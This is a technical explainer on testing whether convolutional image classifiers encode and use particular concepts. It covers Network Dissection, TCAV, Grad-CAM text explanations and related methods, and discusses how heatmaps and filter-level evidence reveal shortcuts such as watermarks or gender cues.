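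## How can filter scores be used to test whether a concept is present?

A filter that adds 10 points to the score of every watermarked photograph of a safe clearly matters for those photographs, but it may not detect watermarks. In a real network, someone has to check that separately by comparing the filter's activations with images in which people have labelled the concept.

### Three separate claims

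"The collar helped the network recognise this dog" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The photograph shows a collar | A label from a person, or from a segmentation model that people have checked |
| The layer encodes collars | Activations that separate photographs with collars from similar ones without, on images that played no part in choosing the filters |
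| The "dog" score depends on collars | A change in the score when we remove the collar, or the activity that it causes in the layer |

A layer can fail to respond to a collar that is visible in the photograph. It can also respond to the collar without affecting the "dog" score, if the network uses that response only for another class. And filters can respond to something that isn't in the photograph, as the bed filters did with the altered photograph of a ski resort.

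An importance score for an unlabelled filter supports none of the three claims. Suppose filter 212 contributes 3 points to the "dog" score. We know that the output depends on this filter, but it might respond to collars or just as easily to fur, grass or the edge of a sofa. A label without an importance score doesn't show that the filter affects the output, because a filter can detect collars very well and have no influence on the "dog" score.

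### Naming filters with Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a way to label filters automatically. They merged several collections of labelled images into one dataset, Broden, which covers about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

The method then treats each filter as if it were trying to outline each concept:

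1. Collect the filter's feature maps for all the images, and find the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and mark the places where it reaches the threshold. Call this mask $M_k$.
3. Compare the mask with the labelled region $L_c$ of every concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

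This score is intersection over union, with the intersections and unions each summed over a whole dataset. If a filter's highest score for any concept is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues count the filter as a detector and name it after that concept.

The 0.5% threshold partly explains why the cutoff is as low as 0.04. If a concept covers 10% of all positions and the mask covers 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.05, even if every position in the mask shows the concept. So a low score for a common concept, such as a colour, is weak evidence that the filter doesn't detect it.

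Bau and colleagues checked the automatic names by asking people whether each name fitted the image patches that activated its filter most. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, people accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method can only choose from the concepts in its dataset. For example, it named one filter "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

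In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues also tested whether a filter's label held on new images. Filter 150 of their scene classifier had matched "airplane" with a score of 0.09, although nobody had given the network labels for aeroplanes. They used the filter's highest activation to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from all its other classes, and were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the layer encodes something closely tied to aeroplanes. However, most of the other pictures probably also lacked a runway and a wide sky, so the filter may respond partly to those.

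#### What a missing detector means

If no single filter matches a concept, the layer may still represent it. In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "filter" was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotation lost no information, since a later layer could undo it and produce exactly the same outputs.

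The drop shows that the original match between filters and concepts wasn't an accident, since random mixtures of the same filters match far fewer concepts. But the rotated layer still encoded everything the original did. So if we find no collar filter, the layer may still encode collars in a combination of filters.

### Grad-CAM's explanations in words

Selvaraju and colleagues combined these names with the Grad-CAM weights. They named the filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, computed $\alpha_k$ for one photograph and one class, and sorted the filters by weight. They then used the names of the top five and bottom five filters as an explanation in words.

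For a photograph of a bookshop, the top filters included detectors for books and shelves, and the bottom ones included detectors for sky, road, water and cars. The network wrongly labelled another photograph "rope bridge", although it contained no rope. The top filters for that photograph included detectors for water and bridges, which helps explain the mistake.

For another photograph, the network predicted "elevator door" and the Grad-CAM heatmap covered a door and a staircase, but the explanation in words didn't mention a door. Selvaraju and colleagues had dropped all names with an overlap score below 0.05 to reduce noise, and the filters that detected doors fell below that cutoff. A concept may therefore be missing from the explanation because of the cutoff, even if the network used it. Printing the unnamed filters and their weights as well would help readers see how much of the ranking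 has no label.

#### Do negative weights show evidence from absence?

Selvaraju and colleagues take a strongly negative weight to mean that the concept's absence raises the class score. On this reading, the bookshop's score is high partly because the photograph shows no sky or road.

That can be right, but it depends on the baseline, as it did for the missing collar. If the sky filter is inactive in this photograph, it contributes nothing relative to a baseline of zero. Its inactivity raises the bookshop's score only relative to a typical scene, where the filter would be active and lower the score.

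The ranking also doesn't show whether the filter was active. A photograph of a bookshop with tables on the pavement might contain plenty of sky and still give the sky filter a strongly negative weight. The sky would then be lowering the score, and "sky" would be in the bottom five even though the picture contains it. We need to print each filter's activation next to its weight to distinguish this case from one where the filter was inactive.

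### Weights that follow the class

In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) measured how much Grad-CAM weights depend on the individual photograph, using 10,000 images and a VGG-16 trained on animal species. The weights of two images of the same class had an average rank correlation of 0.817, compared with 0.076 for images of different classes. So the top five filters for one photo of a bookshop are probably much like the top five for another, whatever is on display.

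The researchers used this stability to recognise species from a description alone. They trained a linear map from a species' attributes, such as a yellow throat, to its Grad-CAM weights. For a species the network had not been trained on, they predicted the weights from the description, then adjusted a new classifier until its Grad-CAM weights matched the prediction.

Fitting the weights requires passing some images through the network, but the images don't have to show the right animals. For birds, the harmonic mean of the method's accuracy on familiar and new species was 37.0% with random ImageNet photographs and still 30.2% with random noise. Since the weights can be fitted without pictures of birds, they are poor evidence that a particular photograph contains a yellow throat.

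Selvaraju and colleagues also trained a map in the other direction, from weights to attributes, and used it to write explanations and name filters. On the bird photographs, the explanations captured 83.9% of the labelled attributes. This doesn't establish that the network used those attributes, because the species can largely be predicted from the weights and each species has a fixed list of attributes. The map could therefore score well by identifying the species and returning its list. The filter names also come from the weights, not from the activations. The paper shows examples in which a filter is active in the right place for its name, but a proper check would compare the activations with labelled images, as Network Dissection does.

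### Testing a direction across filters

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which tests a combination of filters against a concept that the user defines with examples. For "striped", the procedure is:

1. Run a set of striped images and a set of random images through the network, and record the feature maps at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, on the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v$.
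3. For each image of a class, such as "zebra", compute the dot product $v \cdot \nabla y$, where $\nabla y$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. A positive result means that a small step in the striped direction would raise the "zebra" score.
4. Report the share of zebra images for which the result is positive.

Checking the linear classifier on new images tests whether the layer encodes stripes. The dot product measures how sensitive the score is to stripes. A single filter is the special case where $v$ is 1 for that filter and 0 for all others.

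Step 4 keeps only the sign of the dot product. Suppose a layer has two filters and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6). The gradient (2, −1) gives a dot product of 1, and the gradient (0.02, −0.01) gives 0.01. Each counts as one positive image, although the first sensitivity is a hundred times larger. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, for which "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score even if one contributes far more. TCAV also describes a whole class, so it can't explain one prediction or show where in the image the concept is.

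#### Visual-TCAV

Visual-TCAV adds both. It subtracts the mean feature maps of random images from those of the concept examples and averages the difference over positions. This leaves one number per filter, $p_k$, which is large if the concept activates that filter. A concept map then shows where the layer responds to the concept:

$$M(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k p_k A_k(i,j)\right)$$

This is the Grad-CAM formula with $p_k$ in place of $\alpha_k$. The map doesn't involve the class score, so it concerns only what the layer encodes. For the effect on the score, De Santis and colleagues compute integrated gradients for every filter and position and keep the positive values. They weight these by $p_k$ and by the concept map, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and add everything up:

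$$\mathrm{Attr} = \sum_{i,j} M(i,j) \sum_k p_k\, \mathrm{IG}_k(i,j)$$

A network mistook an ox for a dalmatian in one photograph, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" score.

The researchers tested the method on networks for which they knew roughly how much the object and the tag mattered. The images showed cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and some carried a tag, a small coloured square with the letter C, T or Z. The researchers trained five networks on datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images had the matching tag. They then gave each network images with the wrong tags. The network was relying on the object if it still answered correctly, and on the tag if it failed.

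The attributions followed this pattern for most of the concepts. TCAV identified which concepts the networks were sensitive to. However, it gave the objects nearly the same scores in every network except the one with 100% tagged images, even though the objects' importance varied a lot.

The network trained on fully tagged images treated the absence of a C or T tag as evidence for "zebra", classifying any image without either tag as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag almost no attribution. But it keeps only positive attributions, which De Santis and colleagues list as a limitation, so it couldn't show that a C or T counted against "zebra".

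Negative Grad-CAM weights might not show evidence from absence either. The C and T filters could lower the "zebra" score, or they could raise the "cucumber" and "taxi" scores and leave "zebra" as the default. Both arrangements produce the same answers, but only the first gives these filters negative weights for "zebra". We therefore also have to check how a filter affects the competing classes.

### Newer ways to put names to filters

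*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) gives every filter a score for every concept. It first generates a "learning image" of the pattern a filter has learned and overlays it on the photograph. The blended picture goes through the network, and a trained attention module compares the resulting features with a fixed set of concepts. The output is the filter's concept attention, a list of relevance values that add up to one.

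The researchers tried this on two small datasets that they had labelled themselves. One has handwritten digits with 21 concepts, from strokes to whole numerals, and the task is to tell odd from even. The other has ten kinds of animal with 49 concepts, and the task is to tell carnivores from herbivores. The attention to "cornered shape" and "digit 7" rose when they brightened the corner of a 7, and the attention to "seal" fell when they covered a seal.

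Both checks alter the photograph, so they test the attention module and not the labels of individual filters. The values must also sum to one, so a filter gets a highest-scoring concept even if none fits.

Mu and colleagues also looked for filters in neighbouring layers whose concept attentions rose and fell together, and removed the connections between them. On the digits, removing about 30% of connections this way reduced accuracy to about 50%. When they instead removed nearly 95% of the other connections, accuracy was still about 60%. This suggests that the method finds connections that matter, although a comparison with random sets of the same size would be a clearer test.

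On the animals, accuracy fell to 40%, and Mu and colleagues take this drop below chance as a sign of damage to the network's semantic reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the broken network always predicted the rarer class, which would also give 40% accuracy because the two classes split 6 to 4.

#### TEXTER

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, present TEXTER, which finds a classifier's most important units and then describes in words what they respond to. It ranks the units by integrated gradients, keeps the top six, and generates a "concept image" that activates all six as strongly as possible. It then uses CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same space so that matching ones lie close together. From a bank of 130 short descriptions per class, TEXTER picks the ones closest to the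 concept image. For a photograph of a cat, an earlier method that used the features of the whole image returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

ResNet-50 assigned 92% of its concept images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. Since TEXTER selects units that raise the score for this class, an image that activates them strongly should often get the same label. So the result confirms that the six units matter for the class, but it doesn't test whether their names are correct. For a Vision Transformer, the share was only 11% with the original units, but it rose to 99% after the researchers added a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the features so that only a few units are active at a time. Single units in that network seem to be a poor basis for naming.

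TEXTER's descriptions fitted better than the earlier method's, with a CLIP similarity of 0.227 against 0.207 on ResNet-50, while random descriptions from the bank scored 0.205. But similarity was measured against TEXTER's own concept images, which favours TEXTER. The two language models that write the bank are also given the predicted class, so even a random description tends to sound plausible. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that TEXTER can't retrieve concepts that are missing from the bank, so if the network relied on a watermark, the explanation could mention it only if it was in the bank.

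### A test procedure

Each of the studies above supplies only part of a sound test. We could combine these parts as follows to test whether one concept is present in one layer.

1. Collect labelled images with the concept and matched images without it. The best match is the same photograph with only the concept edited out. Otherwise a filter for living rooms may look like a collar filter, because people photograph their pets at home. Editing can leave traces, so the photographs that keep the concept should get a similar edit somewhere else.
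2. Split the pairs into two halves. Use one half to find filters and the other to test them.
3. Measure each filter's selectivity. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) gives a formula for classes, which also works for concepts. If $m_1$ is the filter's mean activation with the concept and $m_0$ its mean without it, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{m_1 + m_0}$$

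4. Correct for the number of filters. With 512 filters and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 26 will pass by luck even if none responds to the concept. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 512, so each filter has to pass at about 0.01%.
5. Measure each selective filter's contribution to the class score. The partner image without the concept provides a natural baseline: replace the filter's feature map with the one from the partner and see how far the score falls.
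6. Do the same with all the selective filters together, and compare the result with many random sets of the same size. The random filters should be about as active as the selected ones, because replacing a nearly silent filter rarely changes anything.

Selectivity is a ratio, so it can be high for a filter that hardly responds to anything. For example, mean responses of 0.02 and 0.002 give a selectivity of 0.82. Reporting the two means as well is safer.

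The ablation study removed filters from a scene classifier one after another, each time choosing the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy for the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of filters made almost no difference, so the loss came from the particular filters chosen and not just from damaging the layer. Removing a single filter that responded to beds cut accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom".

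#### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, we want to know whether a classifier's "dog" score depends on collars, and we look at a layer with 512 filters. We have 400 photographs of dogs with collars and a copy of each with the collar edited out. The average "dog" score is 14.0 with the collar and 12.8 without it, so removing the collar lowers the score by 1.2 points on average. This already shows that the score depends on collars, or at least on what the edit changed. Examining the filters can show how the effect reaches the score.

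In the first 200 pairs, 58 filters differ at the 5% level, and four of these remain significant after the correction. We test the four on the other 200 pairs at the 1.25% level (5% divided by four), and three pass. The table shows their averages on the second half, along with those of filter 17, which contributes more to "dog" than any other filter in the layer.

| Filter | Mean with collar | Mean without | Selectivity | Contribution, baseline zero | Contribution, baseline partner image |
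|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 203 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 340 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 17 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

An importance ranking would put filter 17 first, but that filter does not respond to collars. Filter 340 responds to collars, but the "dog" score does not depend on it. Filters 88 and 203 respond to collars and affect the score.

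When we replace the feature maps of filters 88, 203 and 340 together, the score falls by 0.9. Across 1,000 random sets of three similarly active filters, the same replacement lowers the score by less than 0.01 on average and by 0.12 at most. So the three filters account for about three quarters of the collar's effect on the score, and the rest must come through other filters.

If no filter had passed, we could have run the same test on a concept activation vector, since a layer can encode collars in many filters that each respond weakly. Even a clear result of 1.2 points may not change any decisions. If the next-best class typically scores 9, the network will still classify the animal as a dog without its collar.

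## When is a heatmap enough, and when is filter-level evidence needed?

Testing hundreds of filters on edited photographs is a lot of work, and some questions about a network don't need it. A heatmap may be enough to show whether a network relies on an object or on something beside it, because the two are in different parts of the picture.

### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine, but its accuracy was only 82% on a test set with men and women balanced across the two professions.

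The Grad-CAM heatmaps fell on faces and hair. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, and in the published examples the heatmaps now marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

Seeing where the heatmap was highlighted was enough to reveal this problem because clothes and equipment are in different places from faces, and neither a face nor a hairstyle should determine who is labelled a doctor. The researchers could see that something was wrong without knowing whether the filters responded to long hair, make-up or beards.

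The heatmaps alone were not enough to find the cause. A nurse's cap or a surgical mask would occupy the same region the heatmaps highlighted, and if the network had relied on those, adding male nurses to the training data might not have helped. The mistakes pointed to gender, since the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

The heatmaps also don't show how much gender mattered. The rule "men are doctors and women are nurses" would be right for 85.5% of the search results but only 50% of the balanced test set. The network was right for 82% of that test set, so it must have used other evidence too.

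### Two properties in the same place

An object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap can't separate them. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two directly using CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple coloured solids. One frozen network computes the feature maps for two linear heads, one that tells cubes from balls and one that tells red from blue.

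In the two pictures that the researchers show, a blue cube and a red ball, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two heads are nearly identical. Both cover the object. An invented example with two filters and four positions shows how this can happen:

| Filter | Activations | Weight in the shape head, for "cube" | Weight in the colour head, for "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube detector | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 1 | 0 |
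| Blue detector | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map for "cube" is 0, 0, 6, 0 and the map for "blue" is 0, 0, 3, 0. After rescaling, both become 0, 0, 1, 0, although the two heads have no filter in common.

If the heads follow global average pooling, averaging the gradients loses nothing, so the channel sum alone hides the difference.

#### How TextCAM describes a prediction

TextCAM turns filter scores into words in four steps:

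1. For each filter, find the training images with the highest mean activation and those with the lowest.
2. Convert these images to vectors with CLIP, and find the direction $p_k$ that best separates the two groups.
3. Multiply each filter's direction by its mean activation and its weight for the class, and add the results over all filters:

$$T = \sum_k \alpha_k \bar A_k\, p_k$$

4. From a fixed vocabulary, pick a few words whose CLIP vectors together come close to $T$, with a penalty for choosing near-synonyms.

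In a network with global average pooling and a linear head, $\alpha_k \bar A_k$ is the filter's contribution to the class score, up to a constant factor. So TextCAM also sums contributions over filters, but it gives each one a direction in CLIP's space instead of a position in the image. The cube detector and the blue detector have different directions, so they remain distinguishable in the sum. Two filters with the same direction and opposite weights would still cancel.

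The method can also sort the filters into groups, one for each chosen word, and draw a heatmap for each group. For an American egret, the groups for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlight different parts of the bird. Before ReLU, the group heatmaps add up to the original heatmap. Grouping seems a practical compromise between a single heatmap and 2,048 of them, although the evidence consists of selected examples.

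#### The test with known answers

For the CLEVR test, Zhao and colleagues gave TextCAM six words, three for colours and three for shapes. They tested each head on 100 new images, some with up to three yellow cylinders added as a distraction. For every image, the best-matching word named the correct shape for the shape head and the correct colour for the colour head.

However, the correct word was always the name of the class, so a program that just printed the head's prediction would also score 100% if the head classified the images correctly. The test shows that the filter contributions distinguish shape from colour where the heatmaps look the same, but not that TextCAM would expose a shape head that relied on colour.

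Another test used ResNet-50s trained on different kinds of picture, including sketches and clip art. TextCAM's descriptions of the sketch network were mostly about shape, while those of the clip-art network mentioned colour more often. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of faithfulness, but sketches contain little colour, so describing the pictures without any network would probably produce the same pattern.

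If the cube is rendered on a computer, we could color it red and see whether the "cube" score changes, without looking at filters. Filter-level evidence is most useful when we can't edit one property without changing others, or when we want to change the network itself.

### Removing colour from a shape classifier

Zhao and colleagues tried to change a network in this way. They used a frozen ResNet-50 with global average pooling and a linear head that sorts objects into cubes, balls and cylinders. In its training images, 90% of cubes were blue, 90% of balls were red and 90% of cylinders were yellow.

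To find filters that carry colour, the researchers trained a second linear classifier, a colour probe, on the same 2,048 pooled features. For each of the three colours, they took the 64 filters with the largest absolute weights in the probe, which gave 175 distinct filters because the lists overlapped. They set these to zero before the shape head, without retraining anything.

Accuracy on colour-balanced test images rose from 75.67% to 84.33%, but the heatmaps still highlighted roughly the same regions. Anyone who compared only the heatmaps would have missed a change that affected at least 8.6% of the predictions.

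It is less clear that the network's reliance on colour fell. Accuracy also rose, from 87.67% to 95.33%, on images with the same colour bias as the training set. A colour shortcut should help on most of those images, so removing it should raise accuracy less there than on the balanced images.

We can use the published figures for a rough check. Let $m$ be the accuracy on objects with the usual colour for their shape, and $c$ the accuracy on all other objects. Usual colours make up 90% of the biased images and a third of the balanced ones. If the two sets differ in no other way, then before the change

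$$0.9\,m + 0.1\,c = 87.67\%, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\,m + \tfrac{2}{3}\,c = 75.67\%$$

The same equations with the later accuracies give the values after the change.

| Images | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set | 87.67% | 95.33% | 7.7 |
| Balanced set | 75.67% | 84.33% | 8.7 |
| Usual colour (estimate) | 89.8% | 97.3% | 7.5 |
| Unusual colour (estimate) | 68.6% | 77.9% | 9.3 |

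The gap between usual and unusual colours, which measures how much the classifier relies on colour, shrank only from an estimated 21 points to 19. Each set has 300 images, so these estimates could be off by several points, but they suggest that much of the improvement had another cause. The shape head may have been overfitted, in which case removing many other sets of filters would have helped too.

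A comparison with random sets of 175 similarly active filters could test this, but the paper's main text doesn't report one. TextCAM's words did shift from colour to shape after the removal, but this is almost guaranteed, since a filter with an activation of zero adds nothing to the sum $T$. The colour probe and its labels also determined which filters to remove, so the experiment provides little evidence about TextCAM's own descriptions.

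### Removing filters that respond to text

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, ran a similar experiment with a better control. Their method, MILAN, writes a short description of each filter. It collects the 15 images that activate the filter most, marks the active regions $E$, and looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

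$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any filter. The second term penalises descriptions that fit almost everything, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty. Two models trained on people's descriptions of about 20,000 filters estimate the probabilities.

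The researchers trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes. Half of the training images had the correct class name printed in the top-left corner. The test images had a random name there, usually a wrong one. The network's accuracy was 58.8% on these test images, compared with 69.9% on images without text.

MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 filters examined. The researchers removed each of the 300 on its own to measure its importance for ordinary validation images, then removed the filters cumulatively, starting with the least important. Removing 13 filters raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the text. When the researchers decided when to stop without using any misleading images, the gain was still 3.1 points.

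As a control, Hernandez and colleagues sorted all the filters in the same way, whatever their descriptions, and removed the least important. Accuracy improved by less than 1 point, so most of the gain depended on choosing filters that respond to text, not just on removing unimportant filters.

A heatmap might well have revealed this shortcut, since the text was always in the same corner, and covering that corner would have been a simpler repair. But covering works only for text in a fixed place, and text printed across the object would be in the same place as the object. To repair the network without retraining it, the researchers had to know which filters to remove.

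#### Faces that no class describes

MILAN also helped with a question that a class heatmap can't answer. Other researchers had trained 12 networks on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred for privacy. Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether these networks could still detect faces. The networks have no class for faces, so there is no face score to explain with a heatmap.

The researchers searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and inspected the matching filters by hand. They found 142 face filters in the networks trained on blurred images and 213 in networks of the same designs trained on ordinary images. Some responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. These counts don't show whether any class score depends on the filters.

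### When a filter's own heatmap is ambiguous

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) combined filter scores with heatmaps to look for shortcuts. They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise, because its filters are easier for people to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they multiplied each filter's mean activation by its weight for the class and kept the five filters with the largest average contribution.

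Crowd workers then judged whether each filter responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose one of the last two, Singla and Feizi called the filter spurious for that class. Of the 1,160 filter-class pairs, 160 were spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five filters were spurious.

For each filter, the workers saw five images that activated it strongly, with a heatmap for that filter alone. In one example, the heatmap is enough to show that the filter responds to the ground and not to the water or the sky. In another, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires. So a heatmap can fail to separate two things in the same place even before summing over channels.

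To resolve such cases, the researchers also altered each image to activate the filter more strongly. In the second example, the change emphasized the wires and not the cougar.

#### Testing other networks by location

Filter 361 of one network has no counterpart in another, but the regions that Singla and Feizi marked in the photographs can be reused to test other networks. They added noise to these regions and measured how much the accuracy of ordinary networks fell.

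An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, cut this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any region of the bird, such as its head, cut it by at most 4.6. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the surroundings. The evidence requires only location information, because the water and the bird's head are in different places.

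The same test wouldn't work for the cougar and the wires because the noise would disturb both. Singla and Feizi also warn that their approach might miss signals with no clear location in the image. A filter may encode these signals, but neither its heatmap nor an altered image would make them obvious to a crowd worker.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the doctor-nurse case, the faces were in the photographs the researchers were already looking at, so they didn't have to guess which images to inspect. A hospital tag that appears on a few X-rays is harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant if adding the signal to an image switched the prediction to the class linked to that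 signal more than 85% of the time.

The study tested four kinds of pixel heatmap, TCAV, and a method that finds influential training images. Grad-CAM was not among the methods in the main text, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of networks that relied on it usually marked it. On images without the tag, three of the four methods produced different heatmaps for reliant and normal networks, with average similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 (1 means identical). But separately trained networks may produce different heatmaps anyway, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

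Heatmaps also often highlighted a tag that the network ignored. In dog-breed classifiers, plain gradient heatmaps matched the tag slightly better in networks that ignored it (0.76) than in networks that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and measure the score, but it isn't enough to show that the network relies on the tag.

TCAV, which tests a direction across filters, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it failed to detect the blur. It gave fewer false alarms. In a separate study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network. The table gives the median ratings for networks that relied on a shortcut.

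| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw TCAV results and knew what to look for clearly rejected the network. So evidence from filters helped people confirm a suspicion, but they still needed to have one first. The question remains open. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations on this task, and claims in its subtitle that some of them "may be effective".

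With Singla and Feizi's approach, people don't have to suspect a problem in advance, because they look at whatever the top filters respond to. But what they find depends on how many filters they look at. Spurious filters were more common in fourth and fifth place than nearer the top, so a list of five per class probably misses some.

### Matching the evidence to the question

The table assumes that the heatmap itself is accurate, which at the last convolutional layer depends on what follows that layer.

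| Question | Evidence needed | Is a heatmap enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network rely on the object or on something elsewhere in the picture? | A heatmap, followed by a change to the highlighted region to see whether the score moves | Usually enough to raise the suspicion |
| Which of several properties in the same place does it use? | Images that differ in only one property, or contributions from filters whose labels have been checked | No |
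| Does a layer encode something that no class describes? | Filter activations on labelled images | No |
| Which filters should we remove to repair the network? | The effect of removing them, compared with removing similar filters that don't respond to the concept | No |
| Does a property of the whole image matter, such as blur? | Copies of the image with and without that property | No |
| Is there a shortcut that nobody has thought of? | Accuracy on separate groups of images, and a look at what the most important filters respond to | Only if the shortcut is visible in the images inspected |

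## When does filter-level importance mislead?

The scores described so far mostly treat each filter as a unit with one label, one contribution and one effect when removed. Training rewards correct classifications, but it doesn't guarantee that filters work this way. A network could classify correctly with a single collar filter, with forty filters that each respond weakly to collars, or with a filter that responds to both collars and bicycle chains.

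### One concept, many filters

Broden has labels for far more concepts than AlexNet's last convolutional layer has filters. If a layer represents more concepts than it has filters, it must represent some of them with combinations of filters. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much these combinations add over single filters.

For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they found the filter whose strongest activations best outlined the concept. They then learned a weight $w_k$ for every filter in the layer and marked a position $p$ as showing the concept if

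$$\sum_k w_k\,[A_k(p) > T_k] > 0$$

The bracket is 1 where filter $k$ exceeds its threshold $T_k$ and 0 elsewhere. A single filter is a combination with only one nonzero weight, so combining filters has a built-in advantage on the training images. The comparison therefore used separate validation images.

In the last layer, the combination of filters outlined 75.7% of concepts at least as well as the best single filter. When the task was only to tell whether an image contained the concept, the combination did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts. Most of the failures in the second task seem to come from a lack of data, since 103 of the 133 concepts on which the combination did worse had at most 20 positive training images.

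Outlining a concept worked best with about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. However, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses 16 filters for its reduced version of Net2Vec.

Any list of the top five filters can leave out an effect that is spread across many filters. If 16 filters each add 0.2 points to the "dog" score because of a collar, together they add 3.2 points, but the list may include none of them.

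Learned weights show that someone with labelled images could combine the filters in this way, not that the network itself does. For 82% of concepts in the last layer, a filter's overlap with the concept correlated significantly with its learned weight (negative weights counted as zero). Ranking filters one by one therefore still tends to find relevant filters, but looking only at the top one misses others.

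### One filter, several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi show a filter that outlines the bodies of sheep, horses and cows. It might respond to three concepts, or to one that has no label in Broden, such as "torso of a farm animal".

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to tell these cases apart by replacing a filter's name with a logical formula. They examined the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Starting from single concepts, they added others with AND, OR and NOT, and kept the ten best formulas at each step. Network Dissection would name one filter "bullring", with an overlap score of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that covers tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields scores 0.17. If an explanation printed "bullring" for a photograph of a tennis court, the filter would be active but its name would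 be too narrow.

Across all filters, the mean score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 filters and their formulas by hand.

| What the formula describes | Filters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts | 50 | Kinds of tower |
| A visual pattern that Broden doesn't name | 28 | Cradles, buses and fire escapes, which share vertical rails |
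| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | Water that isn't blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | – |

So about 31% of the sample mixed unrelated concepts. That share depends on the researchers' judgement and on the search, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search may miss the best formula. Even the mean of 0.099 leaves most of the filters' behaviour unexplained.

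These formulas also describe only a filter's highest activations, a limitation that La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) set out to fix in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Mu and Andreas used the top 0.5% of positions, but a filter's contribution adds up the activations at all positions, weighted by their gradients. Suppose a filter has an activation of 10 at one position on a collar and 1 at each of 100 positions on grass, with a gradient of 0.1 everywhere. Its label would be "collar", but the grass would supply 10 of the 11 points in its contribution.

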